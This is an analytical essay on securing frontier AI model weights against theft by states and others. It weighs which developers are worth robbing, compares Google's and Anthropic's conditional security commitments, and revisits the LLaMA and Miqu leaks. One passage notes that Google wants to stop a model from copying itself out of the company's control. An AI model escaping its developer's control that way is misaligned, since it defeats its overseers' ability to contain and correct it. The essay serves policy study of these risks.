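Hacking ability matters more to an intelligence agency. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models, tests them on a 32-step attack on a simulated network. Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed the attack in April 2026, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so in May. For about a month, Anthropic's security mattered a great deal because a state that wanted to steal a model with this ability could get one only from Anthropic, whereas from May it could also target OpenAI.

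GPT-6 Astra had a similar advantage in mathematics. When Epoch ran models on unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, as part of its FrontierMath project, Astra solved two and its rivals solved none. With so few problems solved, chance could explain a rival's score. A rival that was just as able, and solved two such problems on average, would still solve none about 14% of the time.

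The software used to run a model can greatly change its score on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that people can solve. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* claims a score of 99.9%. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the test, confirmed that score with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's memory. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software that ARC Prize uses to compare developers. On that fairer comparison, it was still far ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, which had scored 30.2% in July, although Astra was also the newer model by about six weeks. A thief would get the weights but not necessarily the surrounding software, so the lower figure may be a better guide to what the theft is worth.

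For easier work, these differences may not matter. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that Fable 5.2 is not noticeably better than Opus 5.5 for most purposes, and that its advantage is in difficult, complex or long tasks. A state that wants to summarise intercepted documents could take either model, but it would have fewer models to choose from if it wanted to find unknown flaws in well-defended software.

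### The open-weight baseline

A state that steals a closed model's weights gains only that model's advantage over the open-weight models it could have downloaded for free. Epoch estimates that open-weight models are about four months behind the best closed ones. The UK AI Security Institute puts the lag at four to seven months on cyber tasks. 80,000 Hours gives a figure of six and a half months, but for the gap between Chinese and American models.

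These lags are short enough that the gap between OpenAI and Anthropic matters. At 14 points a year, a four-month lag equals 4.7 points on Epoch's index, which would put the best open-weight model at about 162 when GPT-6 Astra was at 167. Fable 5.1 would then be only 2.3 months ahead of the best open-weight model, 1.7 months less than Astra. A thief who stole Fable 5.1 instead of Astra would therefore give up more than two-fifths of the lead that Astra offered.

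Under the earlier rule, which multiplies the chance of theft by the months gained, a 20% chance of stealing Astra would be worth as much to a state as a 35% chance of stealing Fable 5.1. With a seven-month lag, the 35% would fall to about 26%. The further both companies are ahead of the baseline, the closer they are to being equally valuable targets.

The lag has almost disappeared in some kinds of work. Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.2 is the new leading open weights model* (2026) found in June that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was about level with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on a test of professional knowledge work. GPT-5.5 had completed the 32-step attack only a month before, but a good score on office work doesn't show that GLM-5.2 could have done the same. PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier* reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro beat GPT-6 Astra on a financial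 research benchmark. Kimi K3.1 Pro also came top on one of the nine evaluations in version 5 of the Intelligence Index.

Overall, though, version 5 makes open-weight models look much weaker than the previous version did. In October, Kimi K3.1 Pro trailed the best closed model by 12 points, whereas the best open-weight model had trailed by 3 points in the previous version. Kimi scored 34% on Terminal-Bench-Science, against Astra's 63%. By mid-November the overall gap had grown to 19 points, which would be more than nine months of progress at two points a month.

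That figure is hard to reconcile with Epoch's four months. One possible reason is that 60% of version 5 relies on private questions or answers, which developers can't train their models on. If open-weight developers had benefited more from public tests, private tests would lower their scores more. The new tests may also be harder in areas where closed models are strong. A point may take longer to gain at some levels of the index than at others, so a conversion from points to time that is reasonable for a three-point gap could be badly wrong for a 19-point gap.

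Users see a smaller difference. Google's best model is 39 points ahead of the highest-placed Kimi model on Arena. By the usual formula for such ratings, people can be expected to prefer Google's answer about 56% of the time. For building web pages, Fable 5.2 is 141 points ahead of Kimi K3.1 Pro, so people would be expected to prefer Fable's work 69% of the time.

### Which developers are worth robbing

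A state gains little by stealing from a developer whose model is no better than the baseline, however easy the theft. In July, Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 and the open-weight GLM-5.2 both scored 51 on the Intelligence Index. A week later, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that Kimi K3, which became a leading open-weight model, was within three points of Claude Fable 5. That also put it ahead of xAI's Grok 4.5. On general ability alone, a state would soon have had little reason to steal from Meta or xAI, even if one of them had been the least secure developer in the country.

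The baseline can also rise suddenly. When version 5 appeared on 27 October, Moonshot had not yet released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, and the best models that anyone could download scored 32. Moonshot released the weights soon afterwards, and the baseline rose to 46. Gemini 4 Argon's lead over it fell from 18 points to 4, although Argon had not changed. Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller Anthropic model that scored 36, went from 4 points ahead of the baseline to 10 points behind.

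By mid-November only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google clearly had models far above the baseline. Meta and xAI may have had something worth stealing for a particular purpose. Mistral had released the weights of Large 4, so nobody needed to steal them. Fewer than nine of the nine companies that received the senators' letters in April therefore had weights worth stealing, even if all nine have poor security.

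The argument can still hold with three developers, since it requires only one other holder that has a similar model and is easier to steal from. But the most tempting examples, new or careless companies with mediocre models, no longer support it. A similar comparison between models matters for policies that let a developer relax its security when a less protected competitor has an equivalent model.

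Fewer developers doesn't necessarily mean fewer holders. OpenAI sells access to GPT-6 Astra through Amazon's cloud service as well as its own, so a copy of the weights may be on servers OpenAI doesn't run. A cloud host that never trained a competitive model could still hold some of the most valuable weights.

A state short of chips may also rank the models differently. Opus 5.5 scored 58 at its highest effort setting, which uses the most computing power per task, but only 35 at its lowest, and the highest setting cost customers about ten times as much. A state that had to economise on computing power could get worse results from stolen Opus weights than from Kimi K3.1 Pro at full effort. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol scored within four points of Opus 5.5 at about an eighth of the cost per task, so it might be the better model to steal for running thousands of copies.

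### Models the public cannot use

Public scores may understate what a thief would get, because some of the most capable versions are not on general sale. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, and Anthropic offers Mythos only to organisations it has approved. PYMNTS reports that OpenAI likewise limits GPT-6 Cyber to approved security customers, and that the model found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser during testing.

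The safeguards also affect test results. When the earlier Claude Fable 5 refused a request, testers could pass it to the older Opus 4.8. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, this happened on roughly 8% of the tasks in the Intelligence Index, and nobody could independently test the unreleased Mythos 5. Removing the safeguards could therefore have raised Fable's overall score by at most about eight points, and probably by much less, since Opus 4.8 could do many of the tasks. But the refused requests were the sensitive ones, so a state that wanted the model for hacking could gain much more than the change in the overall score.

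Developers also have models they haven't released yet. Anthropic's engineers used Fable 5.2 for difficult software work before its launch. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* gives the model's knowledge cutoff as April 2026, and OpenAI released the model in September, so an early version could have existed inside the company for much of the summer. Outsiders have no reliable way to compare such models. Epoch AI reports results on its own benchmarks only for models it can run itself, which excludes models a company uses only internally.

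A modest difference in release schedules could reverse the public ranking. Suppose, purely for illustration, that in September Anthropic's best internal model was three months ahead of Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's was one month ahead of GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic would then be 0.3 months ahead, despite OpenAI's public lead of 1.7 months. A developer that tests for longer before each release will look further behind than it is.

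The weakest-developer argument applies less well to unreleased models, because a company has less reason to give cloud hosts and business partners a copy before it starts selling the model. A state that wants the newest weights may therefore have to break into the developer or the data centres where it trains its models. Waiting until release would give it more possible targets.

### A lead when AI speeds up research

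A lead of a few months may become more valuable if AI speeds up the development of its successors. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra is the first public model OpenAI has rated "High" for AI self-improvement, meaning its ability to speed up the development of new AI. This ability falls well short of automating the whole process. Hong tested six models, including GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2, on real tasks from Epoch's work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

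If AI nevertheless doubled the rate of progress, from 14 index points a year to 28, a lead of 1.7 months would be worth four points instead of two. If progress were four times as fast, the lead would be worth eight points, about the current difference between models seven months apart. Two developers could then move further apart in ability even if they released models on the same dates as before, and the near-equivalence of autumn 2026 might not last.

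The same acceleration would make theft more attractive, but a stolen model wouldn't speed up the thief's work as much as it does the developer's unless the thief had similar computing power and staff. If the developer advanced by 28 points a year and the thief by 14, the thief would fall behind by more than a point every month after the theft. If the thief could match the developer's pace, it would keep the advantage it gained from the theft. China's much smaller supply of chips makes matching that pace harder, though a state might put most of its chips into this project.

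### How a stolen copy ages

Even without such acceleration, newer models soon match a stolen one. GPT-6 Astra was among the best models in the world when it came out in early September. By 17 November, OpenAI was selling GPT-6.2 Sol, which had the same score on the Intelligence Index at about 15% of the cost per task. Artificial Analysis now labels GPT-6 Astra as deprecated. A state that had stolen it for ordinary office work or programming would have had less than eleven weeks' use of it before it could buy the same ability cheaply.

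Buying access isn't a full substitute for stealing the weights when the purpose is hacking or something else developers forbid, because the developer can monitor the customer and refuse requests. The stolen copy remains useful until an open-weight model catches up, which the Institute estimates takes four to seven months for cyber tasks. Its value also depends on how quickly the thief puts it to work.

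If a copy starts four months ahead of the baseline and loses one month of its lead every month, its lead averages two months and lasts four, for a total advantage of 8 (the average lead multiplied by its duration). A thief who needs a month to assemble chips and get the model running starts with a three-month lead and a total of 4.5, so the delay reduces the advantage by 44%. A copy that starts only 2.3 months ahead has a total of about 2.6, less than a third of the four-month copy's. A state that cares about using its lead over time therefore has more reason to go after the best model than it would if it compared only the starting leads.

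A stolen copy doesn't get worse, and some of what a state does with it will last. Passwords or documents stolen with it in the first month remain useful after better models appear, and a hidden way into a foreign network may stay open for years. A state that still has access to the developer's systems could also replace its copy with each new release. Removing an intruder is therefore valuable even after a theft, because the state is then left with a model that open-weight developers may match within months.

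## What developers promise on weight security, and on what conditions

Google and Anthropic both publish how much security they think a model's weights need at a given level of ability. Both also make part of their plans depend on their competitors, because one company's strong security does less for the public if a thief can get a similar model elsewhere. This is much the same reasoning as the weakest-developer argument. But such conditions could let the least secure developer set the level of security for everyone.

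Anthropic published the first policy of this kind in September 2023, and eleven other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund's analysis for the research organisation GovAI. Having a policy doesn't commit a company to any particular level of security, but Google and Anthropic both refer to RAND's scale and explain what they might do if competitors fell short.

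### The two sets of promises

Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), released in April, defines abilities that could let a model contribute to severe harm and recommends a security level for each. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry.

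| What the model can do | Google's recommended level | Anthropic's own plan | Anthropic's recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help people with modest skills or resources make chemical or biological weapons | SL2+ | Existing "ASL-3" protections, or better | Precautions against opportunistic theft |
| Replace the rare experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons | No separate level | At least as strong as ASL-3 | Roughly SL4 |
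| Give substantial help with severe cyberattacks | SL2+ | No threshold | No threshold |
| Speed up AI research dramatically | SL3 | Research into much stronger security, and full logs of critical AI development | Roughly SL4 |
| Do the work of AI research teams | SL4, if the whole field adopts it | Same as the row above | Roughly SL4 |

SL2+ is Google's own addition to RAND's scale. It adds measures to SL2, such as background checks, a dedicated insider-risk team and staff who can respond to a break-in at any hour, to protect against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. In April, Google raised its recommendation for the weapons and cyber thresholds to SL2+ from the plain SL2 in version 2.0. Google follows RAND's goals for each level but not RAND's list of concrete measures. That leaves room for better methods, but outsiders can't check the promise against the list.

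ASL-3, which is easy to confuse with RAND's SL3, is Anthropic's name for a set of protections it activated in May 2025. They include security for the weights and filters on what users can ask. That same month, Anthropic narrowed the security requirement so that it no longer covers sophisticated insiders or any insider whom a state has compromised. Previously, the requirement excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state.

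Anthropic reasoned that the main biological danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which was more likely to result from a trick that defeats the filters than from theft. It also reasoned that only a few employees could steal the weights. This reasoning suits the biological threat, but a state trying to obtain a model needs only one of those employees. Google's SL2+ does cover insiders, though Google doesn't specify how sophisticated an insider it means.

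Neither company promises unconditionally to keep out a state. Google recommends SL4, which RAND associates with stopping most standard state operations, only once a model can fully automate the work of any of Google's AI research teams. For a model that greatly helps with cyberattacks, Google recommends SL2+, though it accepts that states might want such a model. It thinks the innovation lost to stronger security would probably outweigh the benefits, because defenders could also use AI and society could adapt.

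Google points out that the people a model would help most with weapons are unlikely to be capable of stealing it. But a more capable group could steal the weights and sell or leak them to those people, and Google itself warns that a leak could be highly damaging.

Anthropic's industry recommendation for automated research is stricter about state-backed theft. Under it, a developer should make a strong argument that stealing the weights would not make even a group backed by a top-tier state much more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic expects this to require roughly SL4, which would not be enough if the state made the theft a top priority. RAND reserves SL5 for defense against those operations.

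The recommended level of security also depends on who has joined an agreement. In Anthropic's scheme, security has to withstand the strongest plausible attacker that is outside a credible industry-wide safety regime, because members of the regime needn't treat one another as threats. A state that joined and complied could therefore lower the level of security everyone needs. But if it joined and kept stealing, it would face weaker defenses, so lowering security safely depends on knowing that the state has stopped.

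### Who checks

Developers mostly check their own weight security. Google subjects its infrastructure to penetration tests, in which testers try to break in, and an internal body decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Google involves outside experts when it considers this necessary or appropriate, but it has not committed to regular outside reviews of its weight security.

Anthropic commissions an outside review roughly once a year to check whether it has followed its main procedures, but the reviewers don't judge whether those procedures worked. The company also publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, which describes its models' dangers and its protections. A full outside review of that report is compulsory only if the report covers a "highly capable" model, one that has reached the automated-research threshold, and omits information a safety researcher would need.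 The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern Anthropic, can also request a review.

Williams and Freund conclude that the system still relies largely on self-reporting, since Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to leave out. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz values the reports that companies have written in good faith, but doubts that anyone could design a reporting requirement that would be hard for a determined company to game. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised outside evaluators the same access as employees. Mowshowitz thinks they have not fully delivered it, because they also have intellectual property to hide.

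Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* adds that the nonprofit METR questioned the method of an Anthropic Risk Report while agreeing that the risk was low. Such a review is useful, but it doesn't test whether someone could steal the company's weights. The public has promises from both companies but almost no independent measurement of how hard it would be to steal either one's weights.

### How Google's condition changed

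Version 2.0 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (February 2025) presented its measures as recommendations for the industry as a whole. Google argued that they would reduce the risk to society only if all relevant organisations provided similar protection, and said its own adoption "may depend on" whether those organisations adopted similar protocols.

By version 3.1 of its framework, Google had removed the warning that it might not adopt the framework at all. It still argues that its measures work only if others provide similar protection, and it still describes its security recommendations for dangerous models as "of limited social utility" unless the entire field applies them.

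The condition remains in Google's rule for deciding whether a model is secure enough. Google can accept a model that reaches the recommended level, but it can also accept one that falls short. It can do so if it considers the security adequate anyway, for example because existing protections "match or exceed" those on other models with similar capabilities or risks. It can also accept weaker security, or none, if it judges that the benefits of releasing the weights openly outweigh the risks.

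Google doesn't specify which other models count. Suppose three competitors have models as capable as Google's, one with SL4 security, one with SL3 and one with SL2. If Google had to match the best of them, it would need SL4. If matching any one of them were enough, the least secure developer would set the standard, and Google would need only SL2, even for a model for which it recommends SL3. Google would also have to know how secure its competitors really are, and they have good reasons to keep the details secret.

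A smaller change in wording goes in the same direction. Both versions let Google lower a recommended security level when its model is not meaningfully more capable than others already available. In the 2025 version, those others were widely available models that had "not demonstrably caused or contributed to severe risks". In the 2026 version, they are publicly available models with weaker security, so a competitor's poor security can now be a reason for Google to relax its own.

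How much this matters depends on what "publicly available" means. If anyone can download the other model's weights for free, nobody needs to steal Google's, and strong security would achieve little. But if the public can only use the other model through a paid service, a thief would still have to steal its weights. The exception then depends on the full weakest-developer argument, including the premise that the thief can steal from the other company.

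The conditions leave Google free to do more than it recommends, and Google expects that it often will. Google also describes the judgement as one of proportion, weighing a measure's effect against how much it would hinder innovation. With its resources, Google may well have better security than its framework requires, but the framework gives outsiders little reason to expect this to continue if a less secure competitor catches up.

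### Anthropic's plan and its recommendations

Anthropic's position looked much firmer until February 2026. Anthropic described version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0 dropped that commitment and moved security at roughly SL4 into the recommendations for the industry. The company kept its existing ASL-3 protections.

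Anthropic explained the change as a collective action problem, in which companies that each act sensibly on their own produce a bad result for all. It argued that if one developer paused to improve its safety while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its chance to do safety research on the best models. Anthropic said this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

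Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons in its announcement. Tests often couldn't establish whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, which weakened the case for asking other companies to act. Governments had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety. And although Anthropic had introduced ASL-3 unilaterally at a reasonable cost, the strongest measures might be impossible without collective action. As an example, it cited RAND's judgement that nobody could yet reach SL5.

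These reasons support different conclusions. A company with no competitors would also find SL5 difficult to reach, so that difficulty has nothing to do with competitors' weak security. The impossibility of SL5 also doesn't show that SL4, the level Anthropic turned into a recommendation, is impossible. The collective action problem is a better reason, but it is mainly a reason against pausing unilaterally. Strengthening security unilaterally costs money and slows research, but doesn't necessarily stop it. Pausing and strengthening security became linked because the earlier policy implied a pause whenever security wasn't ready.

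Version 3.0 also added commitments that depend on competitors. They concern delays to AI development and deployment, and apply in these situations:

| Situation | What Anthropic commits to |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has, or will very soon have, a highly capable model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will soon have one | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained |
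| Strong evidence shows that all competitors with such models, or about to have them, can make that argument | Match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay until it can |
| A competitor has a significantly better protection that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

The table has no row for a close race in which one competitor lacks strong protections. If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all had highly capable models and only one of Anthropic's two competitors had strong protections, neither commitment to delay would apply, because Anthropic would not be clearly ahead and its competitors would not all be safe. This is the situation that the weakest-developer argument describes.

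Anthropic's commitment for when it has a clear lead may rarely apply either. Epoch found a median lead of about seven weeks, which leaves little time in which Anthropic could be confident that nobody else would soon catch up. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing even outside the listed situations, but this is a statement of intent, and outsiders can't tell in advance what would trigger a pause.

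These commitments on highly capable models could soon matter. Anthropic's automated-research threshold is met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress has doubled compared with earlier rates, plausibly because of automation, and looks likely to accelerate further. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that in November 2026 METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. The researchers thought that AI's own help was much of the reason. This isn't the same measurement, because Anthropic's comparison uses overall capability and a baseline without much help from AI, but it is similar enough to suggest that the threshold may not be far off.

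### What GovAI's researchers make of it

Williams and Freund argue that the old commitment was weaker than it looked. The first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless actor about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version widened this exception to let Anthropic lower its protections if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent protections. Anthropic would do so while pressing the US government to act.

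Both the old and the new policy allow for weak competitors, but they have opposite defaults. Anthropic used to start with strong future protections and would lower them if others didn't follow. It now starts with weaker ones and will raise them if others do, or if it has a clear lead. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether a condition applies, so the default is likely to decide many cases. It would matter little if everyone knew how secure each company was.

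Williams and Freund were rather negative about the change at first but later viewed it more favourably. They think the collective action problem is real and doubt that Anthropic would ever have paused. The earlier policy also gave the company a reason not to announce that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so would have triggered expensive measures. They thought an honest statement of what the company will do, with regular reports on the remaining risk, was better than a promise it would break.

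They also suggest that Anthropic could have made more promises that didn't depend on anyone else, such as a minimum level of staffing or investment for its safety goals. For weight security, that kind of promise would avoid much of the problem with conditions, because a company can commit to a budget without knowing anything about its competitors. Outsiders can also check a budget more easily than a claim to have reached SL4.

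### When everyone waits for the others

Williams and Freund's main worry about other companies is that they will use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, without adding the new reports. Many of those companies modelled their policies on Anthropic's. Another critic, Nathan Calvin, complained that version 3 abandoned any unilateral commitment to slow down or stop when Anthropic cannot provide enough assurance about risk. Mowshowitz says that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered Calvin's wider criticisms with examples of costly choices, including heavy filtering of biological requests and the delay of Mythos. These choices are some evidence of how Anthropic will behave, but they don't bind the company as the old commitment appeared to.

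If three companies each promise to reach SL4 once the other two have, all three can stay at SL2 forever without breaking their promises, because nobody's condition is ever met. If all three were already at SL4, the same promises would keep them there. Both outcomes are stable, as with Kunreuther and Heal's airlines, and the promises give no company a reason to move first.

The companies would avoid the deadlock if each promised to reach SL4 by an agreed date on the condition that the others signed the same promise. They would start work once they had all signed, so none would have to finish before the others began. Anthropic's existing condition, by contrast, takes effect only when competitors can already make a strong argument for their safety.

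Google's matching rule can also allow security to fall. If one competitor with a similar model stays at SL2, Google may be able to justify SL2, and another company with the same rule could then cite both of them to justify it too. This resembles Varian's weakest-link model, in which nobody gains by working harder than the least diligent participant. The rule also gives a careless company some protection from criticism, because the company can reply that more careful ones have accepted its level as adequate.

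Anthropic's conditions are less open to this objection. Its plan to maintain ASL-3 does not depend on competitors, so their weakness does not permit it to fall below that level. Its commitment to adopt a competitor's better protection at comparable cost can only raise its security. If Anthropic relies substantially on the weakness of others to justify going ahead when the industry-wide risk is high, its board and the Trust must explicitly approve the decision, and it must describe how its protections compare with those of competitors. The least secure developer can, however, release Anthropic from going further.

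### Whether a weak competitor justifies waiting

In the earlier example with three holders, improving A's security lowered the state's chance of getting at least one model by only 1.8 percentage points while C was easy to steal from, but by 9.6 points once B and C were more secure. Google is therefore right that the social benefit can be limited if others don't take part. But a limited benefit may still be worth more than it costs, so this is not by itself a reason for A to wait.

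If a stolen model would cost society $10 billion (an invented figure), A's hardening is worth $180 million when C is weak and $960 million when B and C are secure. If hardening costs A $100 million, A should go ahead whatever the others do. If it costs $2 billion, it isn't worthwhile even when B and C are secure. If it costs $500 million, it is worthwhile only if B and C are secure too, and this is the only one of the three cases in which A is justified in waiting for the others and making a conditional promise.

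Neither Google nor Anthropic has published figures that would show which case it is in. Google cites "substantial innovation costs" for SL4, and Anthropic says some measures might be impossible to take alone. Both claims may be true, but they concern only the strongest security. There could be many cheaper improvements below that level, and each needs its own comparison of costs and benefits, so a reason to postpone SL4 doesn't necessarily justify staying at SL2+.

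Waiting is also risky because a company that starts work only after its competitors have become secure may be the weak one for months or years. Google may choose the protections for a future model only when the model reaches the relevant threshold, which helps it respond to current threats but leaves less time to build anything difficult. Research and preparation cost less than running a fully hardened system, and they shorten the delay if the others do act. Anthropic has taken this approach with its "moonshot" projects on unconventional ways to secure its systems. By April 2026, it had launched them and replaced the goal of starting them with more detailed goals for the work.

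Fewer companies probably have to cooperate than Google implies. Google writes of the entire frontier AI field, but by mid-November 2026 only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google clearly had models worth stealing for their general ability. An agreement among those three and the cloud hosts that store their weights would remove most of a thief's attractive alternatives. Other companies would have to join as they caught up, but the three would not need a dozen developers to join before their own security did much good.

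### What one company's security still achieves

A developer that hardens its systems protects its own model even if it can't protect other developers' models, and its model may be the one the state wants most. In mid-November Google was five points behind Anthropic on Artificial Analysis' index. OpenAI had been gaining about two points a month, so the gap was very roughly two and a half months of progress. If a thief had to take Google's model because Anthropic's was too well protected, Anthropic's security would have set the thief back by about that much. The benefit is greater when only one company has a specialised ability, as Anthropic briefly did with the 32-step cyberattack.

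Hardening also helps more against thieves who are weaker than a leading state. Suppose a criminal group has a 10% chance of stealing weights from developer A and a 2% chance at each of two better-protected competitors. If it tries all three and the attempts are independent, it has a 13.6% chance of getting at least one model. If A improves its security until the group's chance there is also 2%, the overall chance falls to 5.9%. A's improvement more than halves that chance because the group had no other easy target. SL2+ can therefore be worthwhile even if no developer can reliably stop a state.

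The weakest-developer argument concerns a thief who wants a similar model, so it doesn't weaken the reasons for guarding against tampering or a model's escape. Google designs its security to prevent unauthorised changes to weights as well as theft. A state that wanted to plant a hidden weakness in the model that Google's customers use would gain little by changing another company's model. Google also wants to stop a model from copying itself out of the company's control, which would be just as dangerous if a competitor had poor security.

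One company's example may also raise the standard elsewhere. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls this the "Race to the Top". He asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and claims that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He thinks this works best for the leading company but somewhat for others too. This is his account of his own company's influence, and weight security may spread less easily than other practices because much of it must stay secret. Still, if the effect is real, theft from C becomes less likely when A hardens its security, which the simple argument assumes cannot happen.

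### A delay that no competitor's promise required

In the same November essay, Amodei announced that Anthropic was delaying the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks* reports that the delay was primarily to give the company time to protect the weights better and improve the model's alignment with human values. Amodei added that the company would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied with its progress by January, and that no safety or security incident had prompted the decision.

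None of the published conditions seems to have required this. Anthropic wasn't clearly alone in approaching a highly capable model, and it did not claim that all its competitors had strong protections. Its decision shows that a company can acknowledge the collective action problem and still act first. This is only one company on one occasion, but it is some evidence against the fear that companies with conditional commitments will do nothing until others act.

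Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports Anthropic's account of the accompanying security work. The company described highly restricted groups of computers for its most sensitive models, which should make both the weights and the methods behind them harder to steal. It said it was also replacing outside software with its own and moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security projects. It had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, by its own count.

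That last figure doesn't show how serious the fixed issues were or how many remain. It does suggest that a company with a strong reputation for caution had been running systems with thousands of simple mistakes or weaknesses of known kinds, any of which might have helped an intruder. Amodei thought AI tools were finding issues on a similar scale across the industry. If so, a competitor that hasn't done the same work may still have thousands of its own.

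The delay gives a rough idea of how far a developer can fall behind by acting alone. The best score on Epoch's separate index rises by about 14 points a year, so six weeks amounts to about 1.6 points. Six weeks is also nearly as long as the median lead at the frontier. Amodei described the delay as very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Investors showed no obvious concern. WPXI reports that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, although one day's trading isn't enough to tell how much of the rise, if any, was due to the delay.

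## Two models leaked after being shared: LLaMA in 2023 and Miqu in 2024

A developer's security measures protect only the copies of the weights on its own systems. In the two best-known leaks of leading models, Meta's LLaMA and Mistral's Miqu, the developer had already given copies to people outside the company.

### LLaMA

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four language models, on 24 February 2023. CyberScoop reports that Meta wanted to widen access to AI research and gave the weights to researchers it approved case by case. Government officials and members of civil society could also get approval, according to Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*. The licence prohibited commercial use.

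A week later, on Friday 3 March, somebody posted a download link on the anonymous message board 4chan. The link used BitTorrent, a system in which users send pieces of a file to one another, so there was no central copy to delete. *Runaway LLaMA* describes the download as the entire package, with versions of 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion weights. At two bytes per weight, the largest version would take up about 130 gigabytes and fit on an ordinary portable drive. A model with a trillion weights would be about 15 times as large and so harder for a thief to move unnoticed.

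The leaker's identity isn't publicly known. The leaker may have been an approved researcher, someone who lied to get approval, or someone who took the files from a researcher's computer.

In Meta's own tests, the largest version of LLaMA was about level with the best models from DeepMind and Google. But OpenAI released the much stronger GPT-4 eleven days after the leak, so anyone who downloaded LLaMA had a near-frontier model for less than two weeks.

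Meta sent copyright takedown requests to websites that offered the files. These could remove particular web pages but not the copies already on people's computers. RAND points out that once a model is public, securing particular copies of it has no value. Meta kept sharing weights after the leak, and let almost anyone download its next version, Llama 2.

### Miqu

On about 28 January 2024, a user called "Miqu Dev" posted a model named "miqu-1-70b" on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. VentureBeat reports that a link appeared on 4chan the same day. People suspected the model came from the Paris company Mistral because it used the same prompt format as Mistral's models. Some thought Mistral had leaked it on purpose, since the company often released models without announcing them.

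Three days later, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that the model was Mistral's and blamed an "over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers". Mistral had built the model from Llama 2 to start working quickly with a few selected customers, and had finished the main training in September 2023, about four months before the leak. Mensch also said that Mistral had distributed the model "quite openly", so more than a few people may have had legitimate copies.

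The leaked copy was quantised, meaning someone had shortened its numbers so it would run on less powerful computers. At four bits per weight instead of sixteen, for example, 70 billion weights take up 35 gigabytes instead of 140. Quantising usually makes a model slightly worse. Another user soon posted an unquantised version, but converting the numbers back can't recover the lost detail.

Even so, Miqu did well in early tests. According to The Decoder, it matched or beat Mixtral, Mistral's strongest open-weight model, in most of them, and on one benchmark only GPT-4 did better. VentureBeat reports that it came close to GPT-4 on EQ-Bench, a test of emotional understanding. These were quick tests by enthusiasts, and they don't show that Miqu was nearly as good in general as GPT-4, which was already ten months old.

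Mensch seems not to have asked Hugging Face to remove the files. He commented on the page that the poster "might consider attribution". The leaked copy had a watermark, a hidden mark that can help show where a file came from. A watermark can't recover leaked files, but a developer that marks each customer's copy differently can find out whose copy leaked, and customers who know this may be more careful.

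### How far the two leaks support the argument

Both models leaked through routes that the developer's own defences didn't cover. Mensch didn't mention a break-in in his account, and the employee presumably had permission to use the files. Mistral could have lost the model however well it protected its own servers. Meta could check who was applying, but after it approved them, the security of the weights depended on the recipients' computers and intentions.

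The risk of a leak also grows with the number of recipients. If each recipient independently has a 1% chance of leaking the weights, the chance of at least one leak is 9.6% with ten recipients and 63% with a hundred.

The weakest-developer argument works better for copies of one model than for competing models, because the copies are identical, so a state would get the same weights from any holder.

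Suppose a developer has a 5% chance of losing its weights to a thief, and each of two customers with copies has a 20% chance. The chance that the thief gets the model from at least one of them is 39.2%. If the developer cuts its own risk to 1%, that chance falls only to 36.6%. If it supplies just one customer and leaves its security unchanged, the chance falls to 24%. A developer can decide how many copies of its model to hand out, even though it can't control its competitors' security.

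The leaks are much weaker evidence about what a state could steal. As far as anyone knows, no state was behind either leak, and neither model had protection designed to stop a state. Meta wanted many researchers to have LLaMA, and Mensch called Miqu "an old model". Neither case shows how hard it would be to steal a model its developer was trying to keep secret.

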